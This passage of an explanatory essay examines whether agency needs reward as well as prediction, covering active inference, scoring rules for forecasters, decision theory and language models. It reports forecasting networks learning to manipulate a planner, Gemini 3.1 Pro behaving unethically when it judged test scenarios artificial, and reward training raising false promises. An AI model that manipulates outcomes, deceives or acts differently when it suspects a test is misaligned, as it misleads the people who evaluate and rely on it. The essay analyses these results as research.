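Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the planner takes its preferred action. Forecasts for that action are honest, though forecasts for other actions can still be wrong. Among scoring rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind work, so Hudson thinks honest incentives are unlikely to arise by accident. The proofs assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities.

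Hudson tested the idea by training neural networks in a toy world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training deliberately allowed each network to learn from its influence on the planner's choice. Without competition, the networks became very accurate about the chosen actions, but their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the planner's results stopped improving. With competition, accuracy and results both kept improving. Competition also removed manipulation that a network had already learned. A version with two slightly different forecasts removed it faster than removing the incentive to manipulate did.

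#### Penalising only mistakes

Boeken and colleagues propose a remedy that needs only one forecaster. They score it on an unbiased estimate of a divergence between the true probabilities and the forecast, instead of on surprisal, because only this divergence reflects a mistake. With the KL divergence, the honest forecasts in the bank example all have a penalty of zero, and the 97% forecast has a penalty of about 0.015 nats. The forecaster then has no incentive to cause a run or to prevent one.

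The same change would help a blended agent. If e were the divergence instead of the surprisal, a robot that knew the market's true odds would receive no penalty there, and the closed room would lose its advantage. The robot might still avoid places it had not yet learned to predict.

The divergence is hard to measure. If a yes-or-no event has true probability P, and two independent outcomes Y₁ and Y₂, each 0 or 1, follow the same forecast F, then the product (F − Y₁)(F − Y₂) averages (F − P)², the forecast's squared error relative to the true probability. This method needs at least two outcomes under the same conditions. A robot might get these from a busy street, but a newspaper can't get them from a single bank run.

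### Learning from data the agent produced

The robot's policy also affects its model less directly. The robot acts, refits its model to what it saw, plans with the new model and acts again. Milosevic and colleagues first show that their planning method converges when the model is fixed, then study this loop for active inference. Once the agent refits its model, each new policy changes the data, and therefore the problem the next policy has to solve.

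Milosevic and colleagues prove that the loop has a fixed point, a policy that stays the same after the agent refits its model and updates the policy. The proof assumes that small changes in where the agent goes cause only limited changes in its learned model and rewards. The update is then a continuous map from the set of policies to itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it leaves at least one policy unchanged. They leave open which kinds of model satisfy the assumption.

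The fixed point that the proof guarantees could be a bad policy, such as one where the robot never leaves the closed room. The update multiplies each action's old probability by a positive factor and rescales, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. Any policy that always takes the same action in a given situation is therefore a fixed point, however bad it is, and the proof allows such policies.

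Nobody has shown that repeated retraining reaches a fixed point, or that the model is correct when it does. The two robots with λ = 2, one trained at the hospital and the other in the market, show what can go wrong. Each robot's data support its own choice of job, so neither has a reason to change, although the one in the market scores twice as much.

Milosevic and colleagues suggest that convergence might be provable if the model can represent the true world exactly, the agent infers its current state exactly, and every policy it uses visits every state. The policy would then affect how often the agent sees each transition, but not what the model eventually learns. They think the last condition is unlikely to hold in complex environments, although active inference helps by sending the agent to places it rarely visits. A surprise penalty makes the condition harder to meet, because the penalty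 is largest in the places whose data would correct the agent's model.

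## Does an account of agency need reward as well as prediction?

An active inference agent has no separate reward term, but its designer still has to give it a preference distribution that experience never revises. Researchers disagree about whether this distribution counts as a prediction, and so about whether reward is needed to explain what agents do.

Friston and the philosopher Jakob Hohwy think that an account of agency needs only prediction. They see a desire as an expectation that a person keeps and makes true by acting. Ransom, Fazelpour and colleagues (2020), in *Affect-biased attention and predictive processing*, give the example of someone who wants to drink a glass of water. She forms the hypothesis that she is drinking, and picks up the glass to remove the mismatch between that hypothesis and what she senses. Some people who work on AI alignment would go further and define human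 values this way. In their view, evolution fixed set points, such as a level of blood sugar, and good and bad feelings signal how far a person is from them.

Byrnes (2023), in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, argues that learning what is true and learning what to do are different problems, which the brain solves with at least partly different systems. When the delivery robot predicts an obstacle at 4 metres and the sensor reads 6, it learns the right answer immediately. This suits supervised learning, in which every mistake comes with a correction. When the robot turns left and arrives late, it doesn't find out what would have happened if it had turned right, so it needs reinforcement learning to improve its choices.

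A third view, from decision theory, is that an agent's choices reveal its beliefs and values only in combination, so the same behaviour can fit several pairs of beliefs and values.

Byrnes's argument is strongest for an agent without a world model. An agent with a good world model can imagine turning right and compare that with turning left, much as Dreamer evaluates imagined actions. But the model has to learn from what happened, regardless of what the agent wanted. So the agent needs two training signals, though perhaps not two algorithms, since control as inference can use the same methods as perception.

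Byrnes also objects to the word "prediction". A thermostat set to 20 degrees can be described as predicting 20 degrees and making the prediction come true, but an engineer who wants to know what happens when its spring sticks, or when two thermostats must both call for heat before the boiler starts, will think about feedback, not prediction. Using the word for both also obscures the difference between a thermostat and a computer that forecasts the weather. One commenter replied that similar complaints would rule out Hamiltonian mechanics, a very general way of writing the laws of physics. Byrnes answered that physicists run into Hamiltonian mechanics whenever they solve practical problems, and asked for a claim about the brain that is easier to explain with the free energy principle than without it.

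### Can a frozen forecast make an agent act?

Suppose a designer freezes one unit in a purely predictive network, so that it always gives "the parcel will be on time" a probability of 0.95. Another unit uses this signal to forecast complaints. Because the signal never changes, it carries no information about complaints, and the second unit learns to ignore it. Units that predict the frozen unit only have to learn to output 0.95. The robot's parcels still arrive late, and nothing in the network searches for a faster route.

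Each unit adjusts itself to reduce its own error on data that has already arrived. To choose a faster route, some part of the system has to compare the error the frozen unit would later have on each route and favour the route with the least. That part is a reinforcement learner or a planner, and its reward is the negative of that error. The surprise-minimising agents of Berseth and colleagues work this way.

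One partial reply is that some forecasts cover a stretch of time. A person who expects a group to sing "Happy Birthday" has implicitly predicted the next half-minute, so correcting that forecast may affect more than the present moment. This might make an agent follow a familiar sequence, but it doesn't explain how the agent finds a new one that leads to a goal.

The other reply is that a reflex can reduce error without learning. In active inference, the brain predicts the sensations of a moving arm, and the muscles contract until the sensations match. This works because evolution has connected each error to the movement that corrects it. The robot has no such connection between a late parcel and the right street, so it has to find the street by learning or planning.

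Defining values as set points also leaves most of the explanation unfinished, because the set points still have to be specified. Curiosity is hard to explain this way. If every other part of the brain avoids error, a part that seeks it has to override all of them. Defenders suggest a control system that expects a certain amount of surprise and produces restlessness when there is too little. That could work, but the set point for surprise is then equivalent to a preference for novelty.

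### The Jeffrey–Bolker rotation

*Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) explains a version of decision theory that Richard Jeffrey devised and Ethan Bolker axiomatised. The theory assigns both a probability P and a utility U to propositions, such as "the robot goes to her house". Let V be P times U. When two propositions can't both be true, the proposition "one or the other" has a P equal to the sum of their Ps and a V equal to the sum of their Vs. Its utility is V/P, which is the average of the two utilities, weighted by probability.

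Now shift all the utilities so that their overall average is zero, choose a number c, and replace P with

P′ = P + cV

while leaving V alone. The new utility is

U′ = V/P′ = U/(1 + cU)

As long as 1 + cU is positive for every proposition, U′ rises whenever U rises, so the agent ranks every proposition as before. The new probabilities still add up to 1.

Suppose a customer is equally likely to be at home or at work, and the robot must choose where to take her parcel. The choice matters more on days when she is at home. Before it decides, the robot gives each destination a probability of one half. The last two columns use c = −0.5.

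| Proposition | P | U | P′ | U′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot goes to her house, she is there | 25% | 1 | 12.5% | 2 |
| Robot goes to her house, she is at work | 25% | −0.5 | 31.25% | −0.4 |
| Robot goes to her office, she is at home | 25% | −1 | 37.5% | −0.67 |
| Robot goes to her office, she is there | 25% | 0.5 | 18.75% | 0.67 |
| Robot goes to her house | 50% | 0.25 | 43.75% | 0.29 |
| Robot goes to her office | 50% | −0.25 | 56.25% | −0.22 |

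The robot goes to her house under both descriptions. In the original, her location does not depend on the robot's choice. In the new one, the probability that she is at home is 29% if the robot goes to her house and 67% if it goes to her office. The robot is now pessimistic and expects to miss her, but the higher utility of finding her compensates for this. With c = +0.5, the robot is optimistic and still makes the same choice.

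The forum post *probability is real and value is complex* draws each proposition as an arrow with coordinates P and V. An agent's preferences depend only on the arrows' relative directions, so rotating the axes doesn't affect any choice. The post calls this a Jeffrey–Bolker rotation. The example above slants only one axis, which preserves choices for the same reason.

At first sight the rotation seems to help the view that desires are expectations, since it converts some of the robot's utility into optimism. But it converts utility into pessimism just as easily, and it can never remove utility altogether. Bolker's uniqueness theorem, in Broome's statement, allows

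V′ = aV + bP and P′ = cV + dP

only if ad − bc is above zero and the new probabilities stay positive and add up to 1. If every proposition had the same utility, V′ would be a fixed multiple of P′, and ad − bc would be zero. So every permitted description still contains a probability and a utility. Writing utility as log-probability doesn't get round this either, because the agent then has one distribution for what it wants and another for what it forecasts.

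#### How much freedom is there?

The freedom disappears if utilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, because 1 + cU would then be negative for some proposition unless c were zero, so the probabilities can't change. It also disappears in Leonard Savage's older decision theory, where the probabilities of states of the world must not depend on what the agent does. The rotated robot breaks that rule because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the customer is. To get the extra precision, Savage has to assume that agents can rank any gamble. Broome points out that some gambles are causally impossible, such as a coin toss that decides tomorrow's weather.

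In a more familiar example from finance, *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* points out that an investor may avoid a risky asset either because losing money would hurt him badly or because he overestimates the chance of a loss. If his behaviour changes, an observer can't tell from that alone whether his values or his beliefs have changed. Traders often use this equivalence to simplify the mathematics, pricing products as if losses were more likely than they are.

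In simple cases, a further bet can tell the two investors apart. Suppose the first thinks a crash has a probability of one half and minds losses twice as much as he enjoys gains. The second cares equally about both but gives a crash a probability of two thirds. Each accepts a bet that loses money in a crash only if the possible gain is more than twice the possible loss. But if a bet pays £10 in a crash and loses £10 otherwise, the second accepts it and the first refuses. Under the full rotation, even this bet can't tell them apart, but only if the act of betting can be evidence about the crash.

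An agent may have definite beliefs even though, in Jeffrey's theory, its preferences do not determine a single probability function (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Decision Theory*). Meacham and Weisberg (2011) deny that representation theorems can show what beliefs and utilities are. Choices are also not the only evidence of belief. We could ask the robot where it thinks the customer is, or check which part of its network learned from sensor data. I think such evidence is enough to show that a machine has definite beliefs if its designer trained a separate world model.

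### An unlikely but costly threat

Suppose an animal hears a rustle in the grass, which has a 95% chance of being the wind and a 5% chance of being a predator. The animal loses 1 unit of reward if it runs away, and 100 if it stays and there is a predator. If it acts on the most likely explanation, it stays, and its expected loss is 5 units instead of 1. Running is the better choice whenever the chance of a predator is above 1%.

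Ransom and colleagues use a similar case to argue that predictive processing is not a complete theory of the mind. You walk past the same house every day, and one morning a Doberman rushes at the fence. From then on you watch that fence, although the dog is seldom there. In predictive processing, attention goes to signals that the brain expects to be precise, meaning that they vary little and so are reliable. Ransom and colleagues argue that the fence attracts attention even when the brain doesn't expect precise signals from it, because of what the dog might do. Bayesian decision theory can accommodate this because it considers how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is.

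The best reply is that active inference agents average over all the explanations instead of acting on the most likely one, and their preference distribution can give being caught an extremely low probability. If that distribution is p ∝ exp(u/τ) with τ = 1, the expected surprisal of staying is 4 nats higher than that of running, which equals the difference in expected loss. Staying would provide at most 0.2 nats of information, so the animal runs. If it could look safely before deciding, it would, because looking could reduce its expected loss from 1 unit to 0.05.

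This reply gives the right behaviour, but information gain doesn't explain it. A rustle with a 5% chance of being a harmless rabbit offers exactly as much information gain as one with a 5% chance of being a predator. The animal cares more about the predator only because its preference distribution encodes the harm a predator would do. This answers the objection that active inference can't handle rare threats, but it doesn't show that an agent can do without something equivalent to a cost function.

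Gutter (2021), in *Simulating Affect-Biased Attention in Active Inference*, simulated the dog example. An agent repeatedly chose among three actions, each leading to a different state. Its preferences gave a good outcome a probability of 90%, a mediocre one about 10%, and a terrible one, the dog, 0.001%. After 10,000 rounds in one experiment, the dog appeared once in the agent's favourite state. The agent then chose that state less often, and in longer runs its estimate of the state never returned to the old value.

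But the agent gave the dog more weight than other events. It estimated probabilities by counting outcomes, and Gutter made the dog count as many as 1,000 times. If the agent had visited the state 5,000 times, counting the dog once would add about 0.002 nats to the expected surprisal there, and counting it 500 times would add about 1 nat. The lasting fear therefore comes from the designer's added rule, which gives important events more weight. The simulated agent also learned to avoid the place, whereas the walker in the original example keeps walking past and looks at the fence more.

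### Wishful thinking

The animal has to keep its preference distribution separate from its forecast, or it will underestimate danger. Suppose it uses a single distribution for both, and weights the probability of each explanation by exp(u/τ), with u = −100 for a predator and 0 for the wind. The animal then assigns a lower probability to a predator the more harmful the predator would be. At τ = 50, the weight on the predator is 0.14, and the probability of a predator falls from 5% to 0.7%. That is below the 1% at which running becomes worthwhile, so the animal stays.

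A wishful thinker can still be perfectly orderly. Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023), in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, work out which distortions are compatible with learning from evidence, in the sense that an agent gets the same answer whether it distorts its beliefs before or after it updates them. Under their conditions the distorted probability must be proportional to

(weight of the state) × (original probability)^α

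for some power α. The animal's wishful belief has this form with α = 1, and so does the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, where each state's weight is 1 + cU.

Evidence can therefore overcome a wish of this kind. Suppose the animal finds a fresh footprint that is a thousand times more likely if a predator is nearby. An honest estimate of the probability of a predator then rises to 98% and the wishful one to 88%, so the animal should now run in either case.

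An expectation that gives way to evidence can't serve as a lasting desire. Suppose a sailor is adrift with no food, and his desire to eat is just an expectation of eating. Either the expectation fades with the evidence and he stops wanting food, or it ignores the evidence and he believes food is coming. Real sailors are hungry and expect to stay hungry. A deeply fixed expectation of adequate blood sugar, the reply from the dark-room debate, would explain their hunger. I think this reply is right, but it gives the sailor separate quantities for what he wants and what he forecasts, which is what critics say an agent needs.

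People engage in some wishful thinking. One suggestion is that the brain limits it by using the system that learns from the senses to rule out implausible futures, and by keeping reward learning out of the areas that interpret what we see and hear. A designer can do much the same by training the world model only on observations.

Philosophers have also tried to link desire to beliefs about what is good, instead of beliefs about what will happen. David Lewis formulated, and argued against, the thesis that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. *Desire Expectation Invariance* refutes versions with only two levels of goodness but finds related theses with many levels consistent with Bayesian decision theory, provided that the content of claims about value can vary. Such a theory can handle the lifeboat case, since the sailor can be sure that food would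 be good without expecting any. But the theory doesn't support the idea that desires are forecasts.

### What decision theory would a predictor follow?

The idea that minds work by making their models match reality leaves open which decision theory they follow. A common proposal is control as inference, in which the agent plans by assuming that it has succeeded. The weakness of this approach is that it biases the agent towards actions that were already likely.

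Suppose the robot has to get through a locked door. It can ask a passer-by to let it in, which works one time in 16, or type a six-digit code that it knows. Before planning, it is equally likely to ask or to type six random digits, and random typing produces the right code once in a million attempts. Given that the door opened, it is about 60,000 times more likely that the robot asked than that it typed the code, so the robot asks, even though typing the code would always work.

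The robot can assume success again, starting from the new probabilities. Each repetition multiplies the odds in favour of the code by 16, so the two methods are about equally likely after five rounds, and the code is 17 times as likely after six. Lowering τ has a similar effect. The result also depends on how the designer divides up actions, because the problem disappears if "type the code I know" is a single action that the robot often takes.

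A more radical solution uses logical induction, an idealised method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about a program's own output, when computing time is limited. The agent must already expect to do what it would infer it does, given that it succeeds. This is like assuming success infinitely many times, and the agent ends up maximising expected utility, which is the ordinary decision rule.

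The agent still has to decide how to treat its own choice as evidence. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor offers you two boxes. One holds $1,000, and the other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is right 99.9% of the time, people who take only that box average $999,000 and people who take both average $2,000. But the contents are already fixed when you choose, so taking both always adds $1,000. The logical-induction agent takes one box if the predictor is perfect, but takes both if the predictor is even slightly unreliable and the agent knows more about its own move than the predictor does. In that case the agent learns nothing new about its move from the prediction, so the contents of the boxes look fixed to it.

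Broome discusses a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins who think alike. Each gets 5 if both act nicely and 1 if both act nastily. If only one is nasty, she gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If your twin does the same as you with probability q, acting nicely brings you 5q on average and acting nastily brings 7 − 6q. Under Jeffrey's theory, you should therefore act nicely when q is above about 64%. But whatever your twin does, you get more by being nasty, and most people conclude that the theory is wrong to treat evidence as if it were a cause. Broome sees the same structure when a government considers expanding the money supply and the public has probably guessed what it will do.

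Broome avoids the problem by using Jeffrey's theory to judge how good things are, since it really would be good news to learn that you were about to act nicely, and a causal theory to decide what to do. The logical-induction agent has stricter conditions for cooperating than Jeffrey's theory does. It cooperates only if the other agent's random choices match or closely follow its own, and defects against an agent that merely has the same design.

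The free energy formulas don't seem to settle these cases. Expected free energy averages over the outcomes the agent expects given a plan. If the agent's model treats the plan as evidence about the twin, the agent acts nicely, and if the model treats the plan as an intervention from outside, it acts nastily. Predictive processing seems compatible with several decision theories, so the designer has to choose one.

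### Minds made of many predictors

Kulveit (2018), in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment*, accepts much of predictive processing but doubts that a mind has one set of goals. On this view, evolution inserted many small parts into the brain's predictive machinery. Each part tracks a variable, such as hunger or social status, "predicts" a desirable value for it and signals an error when the actual value differs. The parts affect the world only through layers of models that also contain ordinary beliefs, so beliefs and motivations are very hard to separate. For example, someone whose model strongly predicts failure may act in ways that cause it.

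Decisions then result from bargaining and conflict among the parts, and need not maximise any single utility function. Kulveit compares this to a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the sequence of joint outcomes may not reflect anybody's consistent preferences. A machine that learned values from a person's behaviour might learn only the outcome of this conflict. It could also give one part of the person more influence than another by choosing its questions carefully.

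Kulveit calls the model a best guess. One critic on the forum agreed that inferring values is hard but saw no special connection with predictive processing, because the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation already creates a similar difficulty for a single rational agent. The critic also thought a collection of agents, each with its own utility function, would be good news, because a machine could look for a fair compromise among them. That seems reasonable if the parts can be identified. Kulveit's description gives each part a desired value and an error signal, so the model contains many small rewards and doesn't show that prediction can replace them.

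An experiment could test the claim that people bring about the failures they expect. Suppose an animal is pushing an object towards a target, and an experimenter misleads it about where the object is. Once the feedback becomes accurate, the animal should push the object towards the target from its real position if it wants only to reach the target, but if it wants its expectations to come true, it might first push the object to where it had believed it to be. It might also do this because it knows the route from there better.

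### Language models as self-predictors

In 2026 some researchers argued that language models are agents that work by prediction alone. In their account, a model has no reward or utility function when it runs. It infers which world best fits the text it has read and continues the text accordingly. Its predictions become actions when software carries them out.

In this argument, an action is a belief that is more likely to come true because the predictor holds it, and that takes effect directly through whatever the predictor controls. "I turn left" is an action for the delivery robot if believing it makes the robot turn left. A goal is something the predictor expects that depends on its actions, such as "the parcel arrives by noon". "The sun will set" is not a goal, because it will happen whatever the predictor does.

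The main example comes from tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro by researchers at Google DeepMind. The model often recognised that a scenario was artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It did so more often when it took the scenario for a puzzle or a simulation than when it took it for a trap. The argument is that a model with fixed preferences about the outcome should pursue the same outcome in each setting, whereas a predictor does whatever fits the kind of scenario it seems to be in.

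Language models first learn by reducing their prediction error on text that people wrote. When a model later writes a reply, there is no recorded text to compare it with, so choosing a likely word doesn't reduce any error. It is therefore accurate to say that the model was trained to predict, but not that it tries to minimise prediction error.

Most of these models have also been trained on rewards. In the earlier example of the three replies, reward training raised the robot's false promises from 1% to 91%. The 91% figure is a bad forecast of what the original model would say, and it is an excellent forecast of what the trained robot will say only because the reward changed the robot. Any agent that knows itself well could be called a self-predictor in that sense.

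The Gemini results fit other explanations too. A model whose training rewarded it for solving puzzles might misbehave in puzzles and avoid traps because it learned that doing so earns reward. Researchers could separate the explanations by keeping the rewards for each choice the same during training and varying only the story.

Finally, the definition of a goal leaves out ambitions that seem unlikely at first, such as a child's hope of winning an Olympic medal. The proposed fix is to bias the agent so strongly towards one belief that its other beliefs, such as those about diet and training, change to fit it. This is the same idea as the stubborn expectation, and the case of the sailor in the lifeboat raises the same problem for it.

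The account may still be useful to people who train these models. In one experiment, changing the description of a model's identity affected its rate of harmful choices about as much as changing its goal did. We should expect this if a model acts partly by predicting how the described character would behave.

### Differences in behaviour and in description

Some of these disagreements are only about description. A preference distribution may be fixed, separate from the forecast and derived from a reward. In that case, calling it a prediction or a reward doesn't change the agent's behaviour, as long as the rest of the objective stays the same. The same is true of a thermostat's set point, and of Jeffrey–Bolker rotations that preserve every ranking the agent can make.

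Other disagreements concern behaviour. An agent that uses one distribution for both its forecasts and its preferences will underestimate threats, a mistake it would avoid by keeping the two separate. An agent that dislikes surprise for its own sake will avoid a screen of random pictures even if it likes them all equally. Agents that treat their own choices as evidence will cooperate with a similar agent, unlike agents that consider only what their choices cause. If language models act out whatever story their context sets up, changing the story should change their behaviour even when the rewards stay the same.

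Byrnes's claim about the brain belongs to neither group. Two agents could behave identically even if one learned its model and its actions with a single algorithm and the other used two, so neuroscientists would have to look inside the brain to find out which kind of agent a person is. Byrnes expects them to find the world model centred on the cortex, and the system that learns to estimate future reward centred on the striatum, deeper in the brain.
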